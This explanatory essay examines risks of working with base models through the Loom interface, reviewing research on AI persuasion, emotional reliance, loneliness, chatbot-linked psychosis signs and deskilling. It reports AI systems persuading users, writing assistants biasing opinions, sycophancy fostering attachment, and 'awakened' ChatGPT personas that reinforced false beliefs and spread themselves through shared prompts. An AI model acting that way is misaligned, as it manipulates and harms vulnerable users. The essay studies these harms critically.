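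A base model used in Loom can write as a character who is trying to persuade the user, even though the model itself isn't. Four preregistered experiments reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and Hewitt, 2026) give some idea of how effective a capable persuader could be. They involved 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people, and compared AI systems with ordinary people, the winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and world championship debaters. The AI was reliably more persuasive than the experts, even when the experts chose their subjects, prepared in advance, practised for hours and could earn £1,000 bonuses.

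Its advantage seems to come from delivering a lot of information quickly. After coaching, the experts could match an AI that researchers had limited to human speed and message length. Earlier work is consistent with this. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports that in large experiments, the amount of factual content in a reply mattered more than the model's size or how well it tailored the message to the person, although one study found that tailoring made a significant difference.

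It isn't clear whether Loom makes this better or worse. Someone who branches every few sentences can interrupt a persuasive character and ask for the opposite case from the same point, which people rarely do in a normal conversation with an AI. But a Loom user also reads a lot. In the earlier worked example, the person read 9,000 words to produce 900, and they might remember facts and arguments from the 8,100 they rejected.

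### Whether branching protects the user

janus thinks that seeing several continuations at once provides some protection. They designed their interfaces to feel invisible, but found that the display of alternatives partly broke the immersion. It showed that anything the model said was arbitrary, one possibility among a huge number, so its remarks affected them less than the same words from a person would. They added that they were still affected by "things that feel true to me, for better or for worse".

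This claim is based on janus's experience. None of the experiments above had people steer a base model through a tree. The evidence on wording comes from writing assistants that showed one suggestion at a time, and most of the evidence on agreement comes from chat assistants. The effect of biased options follows from arithmetic, but the arithmetic doesn't establish how biased any particular base model is.

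janus's explanation is still plausible. In the social media experiment, 86 per cent of the assistant's complete suggestions supported its assigned side. If it had displayed five independent suggestions at a time, all five would have been on that side in only 47 per cent of batches. In the rest, the user would have seen at least one suggestion that was balanced, irrelevant or opposed. This might have made the bias easier to notice, and it would have given the user something else to choose.

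The warnings in the Williams-Ceci experiments told people to watch for bias but didn't show them an alternative to the assistant's suggestions, so the warnings' failure doesn't mean that branching, which can show people a contrary argument, would fail too. Still, the failure means that knowing about an influence may not be enough to resist it, so janus's awareness that a continuation is arbitrary might protect them less than they think.

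Branching can't reveal a bias that all the branches share, and reading five versions of an opinion may persuade the user more than reading one. Seeing the wording vary may lead the user to trust the wording less without questioning the assumption behind it.

Loom keeps the rejected branches, so a user who suspects a bias can generate 100 continuations from a neutral opening and count how many take each side. If 80 are optimistic, the user knows roughly how strongly the model leans and can correct for it. Counting takes more effort than sensing that the text is arbitrary, but it would detect the bias in the example of the essay on supervising AI.

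### Whether it helps to write first

People could also write down what they think before they consult the model. Glickman and Sharot's participants answered every question before they saw the algorithm's answer, and they still changed about a third of their answers when the two differed. Because everyone answered first, the study doesn't show whether they would have changed more if they had seen the algorithm's answer first.

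Jakesch and colleagues avoided asking people for their opinions before the writing task because stating a view can commit people to it. That commitment would have interfered with their experiment, but it might protect a Loom user from the model's influence. It may also make the user resist good arguments as well as bad ones.

Writing first leaves a record of a person's original view, even if it doesn't reduce the model's influence. At the end of their experiment, Jakesch and colleagues asked participants what they had thought about social media beforehand. The assistants had shifted these answers too, by about 14 per cent of a standard deviation. People who rely on memory may therefore misremember their original views and underestimate how much they have changed.

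A researcher who keeps a dated note of their view can see when it has changed and look for the reason. If a fact changed their mind, they can check it somewhere other than the model. If an argument did, they can ask the model for the best reply and see whether they still find the argument convincing. The note should stay out of the text they give the model, because a base model that reads the researcher's opinion will probably continue in the same direction, and the researcher may mistake that for support.

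## Immersion and emotional reliance

The experiments on writing assistants lasted minutes, but someone who works in Loom may spend hours a day reading generated text. Flipnash, a commenter on *Cyborgism*, had worked in a similar way, using the version-control program git to track branches, before giving it up. Flipnash posted the warning they wished they had been given at the time.

Flipnash wrote that after long sessions there was no barrier between their own thoughts and the generated text, much as a player stops noticing the controller. What the characters said could then hurt them, and a character can say anything the model gives a probability above zero. It was also easy to lose sleep, especially for someone who felt "the weight of the world" on their shoulders, and lack of sleep made the model's strange output harder to cope with. The model also continued negative thoughts. A user can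 steer it towards solutions, but some worries, such as the heat death of the universe, have no solution. Flipnash advised people not to follow those branches into despair.

janus had experienced the same merging of thought and text, and expected it to become "more enthralling and troubling" as models improved.

### Escapism and attachment

janus agreed that the risk was real, and thought the main psychological danger was the kind of immersion that Flipnash had described. In their view, Loom is less likely than a chat window to make someone attached to a character, because a chat presents one stable personality whose workings are hidden. Another comment in the same discussion pointed to escapism. A base model can be addictive for someone who wants to get away from the real world, so the user's goals have to lie outside the simulation.

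janus concluded that only psychologically healthy and resilient people should become cyborgs, and only if they care more about solving alignment than about escaping. They thought most people who met this description would be fine, partly because the experience is disturbing as well as fun and keeps reminding people why alignment matters. This is hard to reconcile with Flipnash's warning, in which feeling responsible for the world made it harder to stop and sleep.

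janus also said they had talked to language models for a very long time without coming to harm, as far as they could tell. That is one person's judgement of their own mind. People who have a bad time are more likely to stop, as Flipnash did, so the practitioners who remain will tend to be the ones who coped. Resilience is also difficult to judge in advance.

### How the loop feeds itself

These reports suggest a loop with four steps.

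1. The text so far determines which continuations the model is likely to write.
2. The person keeps the one that resonates most with them.
3. That passage joins the text and makes similar passages more likely.
4. Reading it affects the person's mood, and so what resonates next.

None of these steps requires a fact about the world or another person's opinion. The loop can come to focus on one subject, as it did in janus's early sessions. janus was preoccupied with GPT-3, and the stories they selected were increasingly about the machine itself, with characters who worked out that they were in a simulation. janus recognised that this couldn't have happened without their own selections, which had been "synchronizing the simulation" to their mind.

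A small model shows when such a loop runs away. Suppose a person is w times as likely to keep a dark passage as any other, and a fraction ρ of the accumulated shift carries over into the model's next continuations. If xₙ is the shift in the log-odds of a dark passage after n rounds, then

xₙ₊₁ = ρ(xₙ + ln w).

Suppose 10 per cent of continuations are dark at first and w is only 1.5. If the whole shift carries over (ρ = 1), about 86 per cent are dark after ten rounds. The share levels off at about 14 per cent if half the shift carries over, and at about 81 per cent if nine-tenths does. So a slight preference can make most continuations dark, but only when the text strongly influences what comes next.

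The numbers are invented, and real models also change subject for other reasons. The formula keeps w fixed, although a tired or frightened person may find dark passages more compelling as the night goes on. Starting a new document sets x back to zero but doesn't reset the person's mood.

Someone talking to a chat persona selects much less than a Loom user does, because a tuned model usually gives one answer at a time. Much of the user's attachment comes from the model's sycophancy instead. Memory also lets the same character return the next day with knowledge of the user's life, which a Loom character normally can't do. Most research on emotional harm concerns chat models, so it bears more directly on attachment than on the immersion that Flipnash described.

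### Loneliness and dependence

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran a randomised trial and a study of usage data, and released both in March 2025. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) reports the trial, which followed 981 people for four weeks and collected more than 300,000 messages. The researchers assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They measured loneliness, contact with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use of it.

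None of the conditions assigned in the randomised trial had a significant effect. The participants who used ChatGPT most had the worst outcomes on average, according to The New York Times' *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*. This second finding is a correlation, because participants chose how much to use the chatbot. Heavy use may have made people lonelier, or lonely people may have used it more. The trial also can't show whether participants would have been better off without a chatbot, because everyone had one.

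The companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), studied almost 40 million interactions, followed about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode for three months and surveyed 4,076 users. Gizmodo's *Lonely People Are Even Sadder After Using Chatbots, Research Finds* reports that people who felt lonelier after heavy use had tended to feel lonely beforehand. This suggests that lonely people are more likely to become heavy users, though a chatbot could still make them lonelier. An older survey of companion chatbot users, *Chatbot Companionship* (2024), also couldn't separate cause from effect. Heavier users had smaller social networks, but they might have withdrawn from people because of the chatbot or turned to it because they had few people to talk to.

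A larger experiment offers causal evidence. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, describes a working paper from CESifo, a Munich research network, on 12,365 French adults. For 28 days, half held personal conversations with AI chatbots while the rest lived as usual. The chatbot group enjoyed the conversations, but by the end they were lonelier, less satisfied with life and slightly more depressed than the control group. They also ate more meals alone and spent less time in person with friends and family.

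The experiment had a control group without the task, so these changes can be attributed to the assigned conversations. The chatbot's effect is harder to separate from that of the rest of the task, since writing about personal troubles every day might lower someone's mood even without AI. Louis Fréget, one of the researchers, suggested that a conversation with AI may sometimes "reinforce grievances or prolong rumination", making people less inclined to go out. This resembles the negative branches that Flipnash warned about, but it is Fréget's conjecture, not a finding of the experiment.

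A smaller trial did compare a chatbot with writing. UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports on 296 first-semester students who spent two weeks either texting a randomly chosen fellow student, chatting with a supportive AI "friend" or writing one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted another student became less lonely, and the chatbot did no better than the journal. The trial is causal evidence that the chatbot was a poor substitute for a person, but not that it was harmful.

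In other experiments, described in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, Julian De Freitas and colleagues found that AI companions reduced momentary loneliness over a day and over a week. This and the French result could both be true, since a conversation may relieve loneliness while it lasts, but a month of them may take the place of dinners with friends. The studies also used different chatbots and different people, so the length of time may not explain the difference.

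### Signs of psychosis and attachment

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated that in a given week, about 0.07 per cent of active users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15 per cent showed potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Platformer calculated that, with more than 800 million weekly users, this came to about 560,000 and 1.2 million people.

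These are counts of warning signs, not diagnoses, and OpenAI cautions that small changes in measurement could alter them a great deal. If the share of users with a condition is r, and a detector catches a fraction c of them but wrongly flags a fraction e of everyone else, the share it flags is

r · c + (1 − r) · e.

If a detector wrongly flagged one healthy user in 2,000, its mistakes alone would produce a rate of 0.05 per cent, or about 400,000 people. It would also miss anyone whose messages gave no sign of their condition, so the true number could be higher or lower than the detector's count.

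Even an exact count wouldn't show how many cases ChatGPT had caused. People who don't use chatbots also become psychotic or manic, and with so many users, some would have an episode while using ChatGPT even if it played no part. The figures do show that people in this state regularly talk to chatbots, which is reason enough to care how the chatbots reply.

Clinical records can add details that the counts leave out, such as whether a patient's delusions began before the conversations and how their content changed. But a case series includes only people who became ill, so it can't show how many people had similar conversations and stayed well. A cohort study can compare the risks of users and non-users, but selection can still bias the comparison. Mania reduces the need for sleep and makes people more talkative, so someone at the start of an episode may chat all night because they are already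 ill. The lost sleep may then make the episode worse, in which case both the illness and the chatbot would have contributed.

### Lopez's "parasitic" personas

For *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, Lopez (2025) read hundreds and perhaps thousands of Reddit accounts by hand and found a strange pattern. A typical user announced that their AI had "awakened", then began posting long manifestos on its behalf, often about spirals and consciousness. Many later shared prompts meant to produce similar characters in other people's chats. On some accounts, the AI eventually wrote nearly every comment.

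Lopez calls the relationship parasitic when it harms the user, mostly by reinforcing false beliefs, and thinks most cases are parasitic. Most cases didn't involve psychosis. The strongest apparent predictors were heavy cannabis or psychedelic use, mental illness, neurodivergence, brain injury, and an interest in mysticism. Sexual or romantic role-play with AI didn't seem to matter.

Lopez's observations are informal. Lopez looked for striking accounts and had no comparison group, so the predictors may partly reflect who posts about such things on Reddit. The timing is more suggestive. Lopez found almost no cases before January 2025 and a surge at the start of April, nearly all involving GPT-4o, the model that most ChatGPT users then had. Users' vulnerabilities are unlikely to have changed that quickly, so Lopez suspects that an update to the model on 27 March caused the surge. Users credited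 ChatGPT's new memory of past chats, but OpenAI released it on 10 April, after the surge had begun. People were also copying prompts from each other, so even a small change in the model could have produced a surge.

One commenter objected that the parasite comparison ignores what the users believe. Someone who thinks they have found a conscious being in distress might post its manifestos out of misguided kindness, and the commenter argued that calling them a host explains their behaviour no better than saying Christians are infected by the Bible. Lopez replied that good motives don't rule out parasitism, since an ant infected by a fungus might feel happy too. A later post, *Persona Parasitology*, examines what the comparison predicts, which is a better test than whether it sounds apt.

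### Which safeguards have results

ChatGPT now reminds people to take breaks during long sessions. OpenAI's October report lists the reminders among changes it had already made, but gives no figures on whether they help. They may do little for loneliness, since *Chatbot Companionship* found no significant direct link between session length and loneliness. Heavy users fare worst, but they chose their own level of use, so that finding doesn't show whether cutting back would help. To test that, a trial would have to assign people different limits and compare the results. Sleep might be a more promising outcome to measure, given what Flipnash described.

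Involving another person would address the loop more directly, because that person can provide the outside view it lacks. OpenAI has described a feature that notifies a contact the user has chosen when the user may need support, and parents can already receive safety notifications about their teenagers. The student trial shows that contact with a stranger can reduce loneliness, but the stranger's role was to talk with the student rather than check their chats for signs of trouble.

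The most detailed results come from changes to the model. OpenAI retrained GPT-5 with help from more than 170 clinicians and tested it on conversations chosen to be difficult.

| Type of conversation | Fewer undesired replies than GPT-4o, judged by clinicians | Acceptable replies, judged automatically: earlier GPT-5 → new GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar emergencies | 39% | 27% → 92% |
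| Self-harm and suicide | 52% | 77% → 91% |
| Emotional reliance | 42% | 50% → 97% |

OpenAI estimated that replies falling short of its standards became 65 to 80 per cent less common in ordinary use. The clinicians found a smaller reduction of 39 per cent, so the new model still gave 61 undesired replies for every 100 from GPT-4o. The clinicians agreed with each other only 71 to 77 per cent of the time, and OpenAI was assessing its own product.

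These figures describe the model's replies, not whether users became less deluded, attached or lonely. Lopez noticed the trend on Reddit weaken in August 2025, when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, which fits the idea that changing the model helps. But many users grieved for GPT-4o as though a friend or lover had died, and OpenAI brought it back within days, after they campaigned for it.

OpenAI had identified long conversations as a weak point, and by October it estimated that its newest models were more than 95 per cent reliable in a set of difficult long ones. A Loom session can be longer still, and a base model has had none of the training behind that result, so it will tend to continue a despairing or delusional text with more of the same. Because cyborgism uses base models, its users lose the safeguard with the best test results and have to arrange any outside check themselves, for instance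 by asking a colleague to read a branch before they continue it.

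## Loss of skill and reliance on providers

The person using Loom has to judge every continuation, though a colleague can occasionally read a branch. Cyborgism therefore relies on the user's judgment, which heavy use of language models might weaken or prevent newcomers from developing. It also relies on the model staying available. People call all of these problems "dependence", although someone can have one without the others.

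### What counts as dependence

Someone has lost a skill if they do worse without a tool than they did before they had it. Researchers call this deskilling. A beginner may instead fail to acquire a skill because the tool does the work that would have taught it. Someone relies on a provider if their work stops when a company changes or withdraws the tool. This can happen even to a highly skilled person if their files, deadlines and habits depend on the model.

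Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, offers notation that helps to keep these apart. K₀ is what a person can do unaided before a period of using the tool, and K₁ is what they can do unaided afterwards. The change is

ΔK = K₁ − K₀.

If an experienced programmer's score on an unaided test falls from 80 to 70, ΔK is −10. They have lost skill because of AI if similar programmers without AI stayed at 80. Two similar beginners might both start at 20, with the one using AI reaching 45 and the other reaching 60. Both have learned, but the AI user has missed out on 15 points. To measure either effect well, researchers need a comparison group without AI, ideally chosen at random, and a delayed test that includes new problems.

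Work done with the tool may improve while a person's unaided ability falls, so it can't reveal loss of skill. Reliance on a provider does show in the work, and can be measured by how far a person's output drops when the tool becomes unavailable and how long it takes to recover.

### Learning with a model at hand

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial with students. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school had four 90-minute mathematics sessions in autumn 2023. Some practised without AI, some with an ordinary chat version of GPT-4, and some with a "tutor" version that gave hints instead of solutions.

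Students with the ordinary version solved 48 per cent more practice problems than those without AI, but scored 17 per cent lower on a later exam that everyone took without AI. Students with the tutor version solved 127 per cent more practice problems and did about as well in the exam as those who had practised without AI. According to Knowledge at Wharton, students who used AI also overestimated how much they had learned.

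The trial covered four sessions at one school and used a model that is now old. Fan adds that the tutor result suggests, but doesn't establish, that better design can prevent the harm.

Adults can miss out on learning too. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 programmers to complete two short tasks with Trio, a Python library that none of them had used. Half, chosen at random, had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. InfoQ (2026) reports that the AI group averaged 50 per cent and the others 67 per cent. The AI group finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance.

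The gap was largest on questions about debugging. Programmers without AI ran into a median of three errors during the tasks, compared with one for those with AI. Shen and Tamkin think sorting out these errors taught the group without AI how the library worked. The researchers also watched screen recordings of the AI users and identified six styles of use.

| How people used the assistant | People | Quiz score | Minutes taken |
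|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 |

People in the first three rows did about as well as those without AI, or better. But the groups are tiny, and people chose their own style, so the high scorers may simply have been more curious. The experiment also lasted only about an hour, and nobody needed Trio for their job.

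Programmers who typed out the assistant's code by hand scored about the same as those who pasted it, so typing seems to matter less than trying to understand. This is mildly reassuring for Loom users, who choose far more than they type. A Loom user who stops to question each passage resembles the two people in the top row, while one who just keeps whatever sounds best is closer to the four who had the assistant write everything.

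In two early pilots, Shen and Tamkin found that 25 to 35 per cent of the people they had told not to use AI used it anyway. Researchers who can't watch their participants may therefore underestimate AI's effects.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports larger experiments with sessions of about 15 minutes. In one, people practised fractions with or without GPT-5 and then attempted three problems unaided. Those who had used AI solved 57 per cent of the final problems, and the others solved 74 per cent. But the researchers had excluded anyone who did very badly in practice, and weak participants with AI could avoid exclusion by copying its answers. When the researchers repeated the experiment with 667 people, screened beforehand, the gap narrowed, with the AI group solving 71 per cent and the others 77 per cent.

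Most of the remaining harm was among the 61 per cent of AI users who said they mainly asked for answers. They solved 65 per cent of the final problems, while those who asked for hints or clarification solved 76 per cent. People don't forget how to do fractions in 15 minutes, so the difference probably reflects missed practice or less willingness to try. The evidence on willingness is mixed. AI users skipped more of the final problems in both experiments, but in the better experiment the difference could be due to chance.

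The longer studies in Fan's review have mixed results. Barcaui found in 2025 that people who had used a chatbot freely scored 11 percentage points lower than others on a surprise test 45 days later. Contractor and Reyes found in 2026 that access to an AI assistant raised unaided scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain lasted at least a week. The people who gained had mostly asked for explanations. Rismanchian and colleagues examined 3.2 million interactions on a learning platform and found that after ChatGPT's release, students did worse on supervised tests of what they remembered and better on unsupervised ones, where they could have used ChatGPT. Fan concludes that AI can raise or lower unaided ability, and that nobody yet knows which effect is larger across the population.

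### Whether experts lose skill

To find out whether AI makes people lose a skill, researchers have to study people who already have it. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021 the centres introduced AI that marks possible polyps on the screen, and the date of a colonoscopy then determined whether the AI was used.

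A standard measure of a doctor's performance is the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous. In examinations without AI, this share fell from 28.4 per cent in the three months before the AI was introduced to 22.4 per cent in the three months after. The confidence interval for the drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

The patients changed as well. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more people from their waiting lists and did 1,382 examinations in the second period, up from 795 in the first. Budzyń and colleagues still found a drop after allowing for age and sex, but they had no record of how long the doctors spent withdrawing the endoscope. The number of advanced adenomas per examination didn't fall. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), a review of AI's effects on human judgement,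 calls this hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill.

Another reason for doubt is that the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of the examinations with AI, which is also below the rate before AI. That difference could be due to chance. The doctors may have lost more skill than the AI made up for, but a change in the patients could have lowered the rates both with and without AI.

One expert quoted by the Science Media Centre asked whether doctors with 27 years of experience could really lose skill in three months, or had just changed their habits. Doctors used to waiting for the AI's marker might readjust within days without it, whereas a lost skill takes time to relearn. Retesting the doctors after several weeks without AI would help distinguish the two explanations.

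*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) reports on one centre that had AI in half of its endoscopy units from 2021 to 2023. Doctors there who had high detection rates improved both with and without AI, according to *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial about the study. This study was also observational, so it remains unclear whether AI reduces experts' skill.

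### Essays and brain activity

In *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025) used EEG to record the brain activity of 54 people writing essays in three sessions over four months. A third used a language model, a third used a search engine and a third had no tools. Connectivity between brain regions was weakest in the language-model group, whose members also felt the least ownership of their essays and struggled to quote them. Eighteen people returned for a fourth session, where those who switched from the model to unaided writing still showed reduced connectivity.

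*Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Stanković, Hirche and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a study of this design needs about 159 participants. It also criticises the study's statistics, because Kosmyna and colleagues ran up to 1,000 tests on the EEG data and it's unclear how they corrected for running so many. If there were no real effects, about 50 tests in 1,000 would still be significant at the usual 5 per cent level. Weaker connectivity may reflect a change of strategy or lower motivation instead of less thought.

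A simpler explanation for the trouble with quoting is that it's hard to quote sentences someone else wrote. The researchers also had no unaided essay from the language-model group at the start to compare with the one at the end, so the study can't show that anyone became a worse writer.

### Why judgement matters more in cyborgism

Cyborgs need to keep their judgement because it's their main contribution, whereas many people can lose a skill to a tool and still get good work from the tool. In the earlier twenty-step example, a reader who accepted one in a hundred bad continuations had an 18 per cent chance of getting every step right. If the reader's judgement slips and they accept two in a hundred, the chance falls to under 4 per cent. They may not notice the change, because they still reject 98 of every hundred bad continuations.

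Even a deliberate test could miss a decline. Suppose a researcher's share of correct judgements falls from p₁ to p₂. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this at the usual level of significance, they must judge about

n = 7.85 · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

passages in each period. For a fall from 90 to 80 per cent, n is about 200, and someone has to know the right answer for every passage. In alignment research, often nobody does.

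The AI Safety Camp team wrote in 2023 that language models add to what people know but "don't cure ignorance". A user has to write a promising prompt, spot invented facts and contradictions, and ask good follow-up questions, all of which are harder in an unfamiliar subject. The team saw this as more of a benefit than a flaw, because it thought people should keep doing the planning. But it means users need to get their expertise from somewhere other than the model. The first practitioners developed theirs before they had a capable language model, and someone who learns alignment research inside Loom may not develop the same judgement.

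Loom might also train judgement, since a person who reads ten continuations to keep one practises criticism far more than someone who accepts a chatbot's first answer. But people improve faster when they find out about their mistakes, as programmers do from error messages. A Loom user who keeps a plausible but false paragraph gets no warning, and may learn to prefer plausible paragraphs whether or not they are true.

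Having the model criticise the person may work better. In a trial by Kumar and colleagues that Fan describes, 968 people practised empathic communication while an AI evaluated and guided them, and they improved by almost one standard deviation on most measures. Pantheon, in which the person writes and the model comments, is closer to this than Loom is. Telling people how they have been using the model may also help. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) reports that such feedback led learners to leave fewer answers to the model and do better on a later test. A version of Loom could show users how quickly they accept continuations, but whether this would protect their judgement is untested.

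### The reply from writing and calculators

People also worried that earlier tools would weaken their abilities. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates tells of a king who feared that writing would make people forgetful. Few people today would give up writing for a better memory, and few engineers miss long division. These examples suggest that losing a skill does no harm if nobody needs it any more. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* notes that the combined research on previous technologies points against a general loss of ability, and that field evidence for such a loss from AI is still thin.

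The reply works well when the tool is dependable and people can check its results without the skill they have lost. Someone who can't do long multiplication can still see that 31 × 29 isn't 8,990, because 30 × 30 is only 900. Many of the tasks people give language models are like this. Shen and Tamkin expect that remembering a function's exact syntax will matter less as coding tools spread, and they left it out of their quiz.

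Handing a skill to a model is riskier when people need that skill to check the model's work. Someone who can't recognise an invalid argument won't notice when a model writes one. Fan argues that earlier technologies took over simpler mental work and schools moved on to teaching the harder kinds, but that people can now hand over much of the harder work too. In an analysis of 574,740 student conversations with Claude, students delegated creating and analysing more than other kinds of work.

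Practising one skill may be how people learn another, even if nobody needs the first for its own sake. Writing bad drafts may teach researchers to recognise good ones, so people who never write drafts may be worse at choosing between a model's continuations. Nobody has tested this with Loom, but it is plausible given the programmers who learned from their own errors.

If models one day judge research better than people do, human judgement might seem as unnecessary as long division, and the main practical reason for cyborgism would be gone. The safety argument would remain, and it depends on a person who can still tell where the text is going.

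### When a provider withdraws a model

Cyborgism's practitioners learned early that a provider can cut off access to a model. In March 2023, OpenAI gave users only a few days' notice that it was withdrawing code-davinci-002, one of janus's two main models, from general use. In 2026, Claude Fable 5 was unavailable for about 18 days after its launch. That August, OpenAI said it intended to end Cursor's access to its models because SpaceX had bought the company that makes Cursor, the code editor METR's developers had mostly used. It proposed a cut-off date of 12 November, 76 days after the announcement.

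These events call for different preparations. During a suspension, users can wait or temporarily switch to another model. Cursor's customers have time to choose another model or editor. Code-davinci-002 had no close substitute, because the tuned models that OpenAI still sold behaved differently.

A cyborg also loses some skill when a model becomes unavailable, because part of what they have learned about predicting its behaviour applies only to that model. Nobody has measured how large that part is.

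Providers can also change a model without withdrawing it, and users may not be able to tell. Their impressions are unreliable; janus, for example, once nearly mistook a new interface for a stronger model. Users can check more reliably by saving a few prompts with the model's next-token probabilities, then rerunning the prompts every month and comparing the probabilities.

*Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee et al., 2026) reports a diary study of ten frequent users who went without language models for four days. Their work suffered from gaps that a model usually filled, and they realised that using one had become an unavoidable norm. But doing the work themselves also led them to reclaim some of their professional values. The study is too small and short to show how much output people would lose in a longer withdrawal, or how quickly they would adapt.

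### Running a model locally

People can avoid most of these problems by running an open-weight model, one whose developer publishes its trained parameters, on their own computer. No company can withdraw or alter a copy that someone has already downloaded. The main obstacle is memory. A model with P parameters, stored at b bits each, takes up

P · b / 8

bytes, plus some working space for the context. Storing each parameter in fewer bits saves memory but makes the model less accurate.

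| Model | Parameters | Memory at 16 bits | Memory at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, small | 8 billion | 16 GB | 4 GB |
| Llama 3.1, medium | 70 billion | 140 GB | 35 GB |
| DeepSeek V3 | 671 billion | 1,342 GB | 336 GB |

An ordinary laptop can run the smallest of these models at 4 bits, but the largest needs a server. Someone without a server can rent one, and can move the model to another company if the first stops offering the service.

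Open models are less capable than the best models that companies host on their own servers, and those small enough to run on a laptop are weaker still. A Loom user with a weaker model has to read more continuations to find an acceptable one. Suppose one continuation in five is acceptable from a hosted model and one in ten from a local one. Writing a 900-word text in twenty steps would then take about 19 minutes of reading with the hosted model and 38 with the local one.

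Outages alone rarely justify that cost. Suppose a hosted model makes a researcher 1.5 times as productive as they would be unaided, and a local one 1.3 times. If the hosted model is down for 18 days a year and the researcher works unaided on those days, their average is

(347 × 1.5 + 18 × 1) / 365 = 1.48.

Even if the researcher got nothing done on those 18 days, their average would be 1.43, still better than 1.3, so for them the local model makes more sense as a backup.

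The balance shifts toward open models for people who need one particular model to stay the same, such as a researcher repeating an experiment or a writer who has spent months learning how a model behaves. It also shifts for people who prefer base models, because companies seldom offer their strongest ones to the public. A Loom user therefore gives up less by running an open model than a chatbot user would.

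Running a model locally does not preserve users' skills, and may make a loss of skill harder to notice. A provider's outage forces people to work unaided and find out whether they still can. People whose model never goes down have to schedule days without it to find out.
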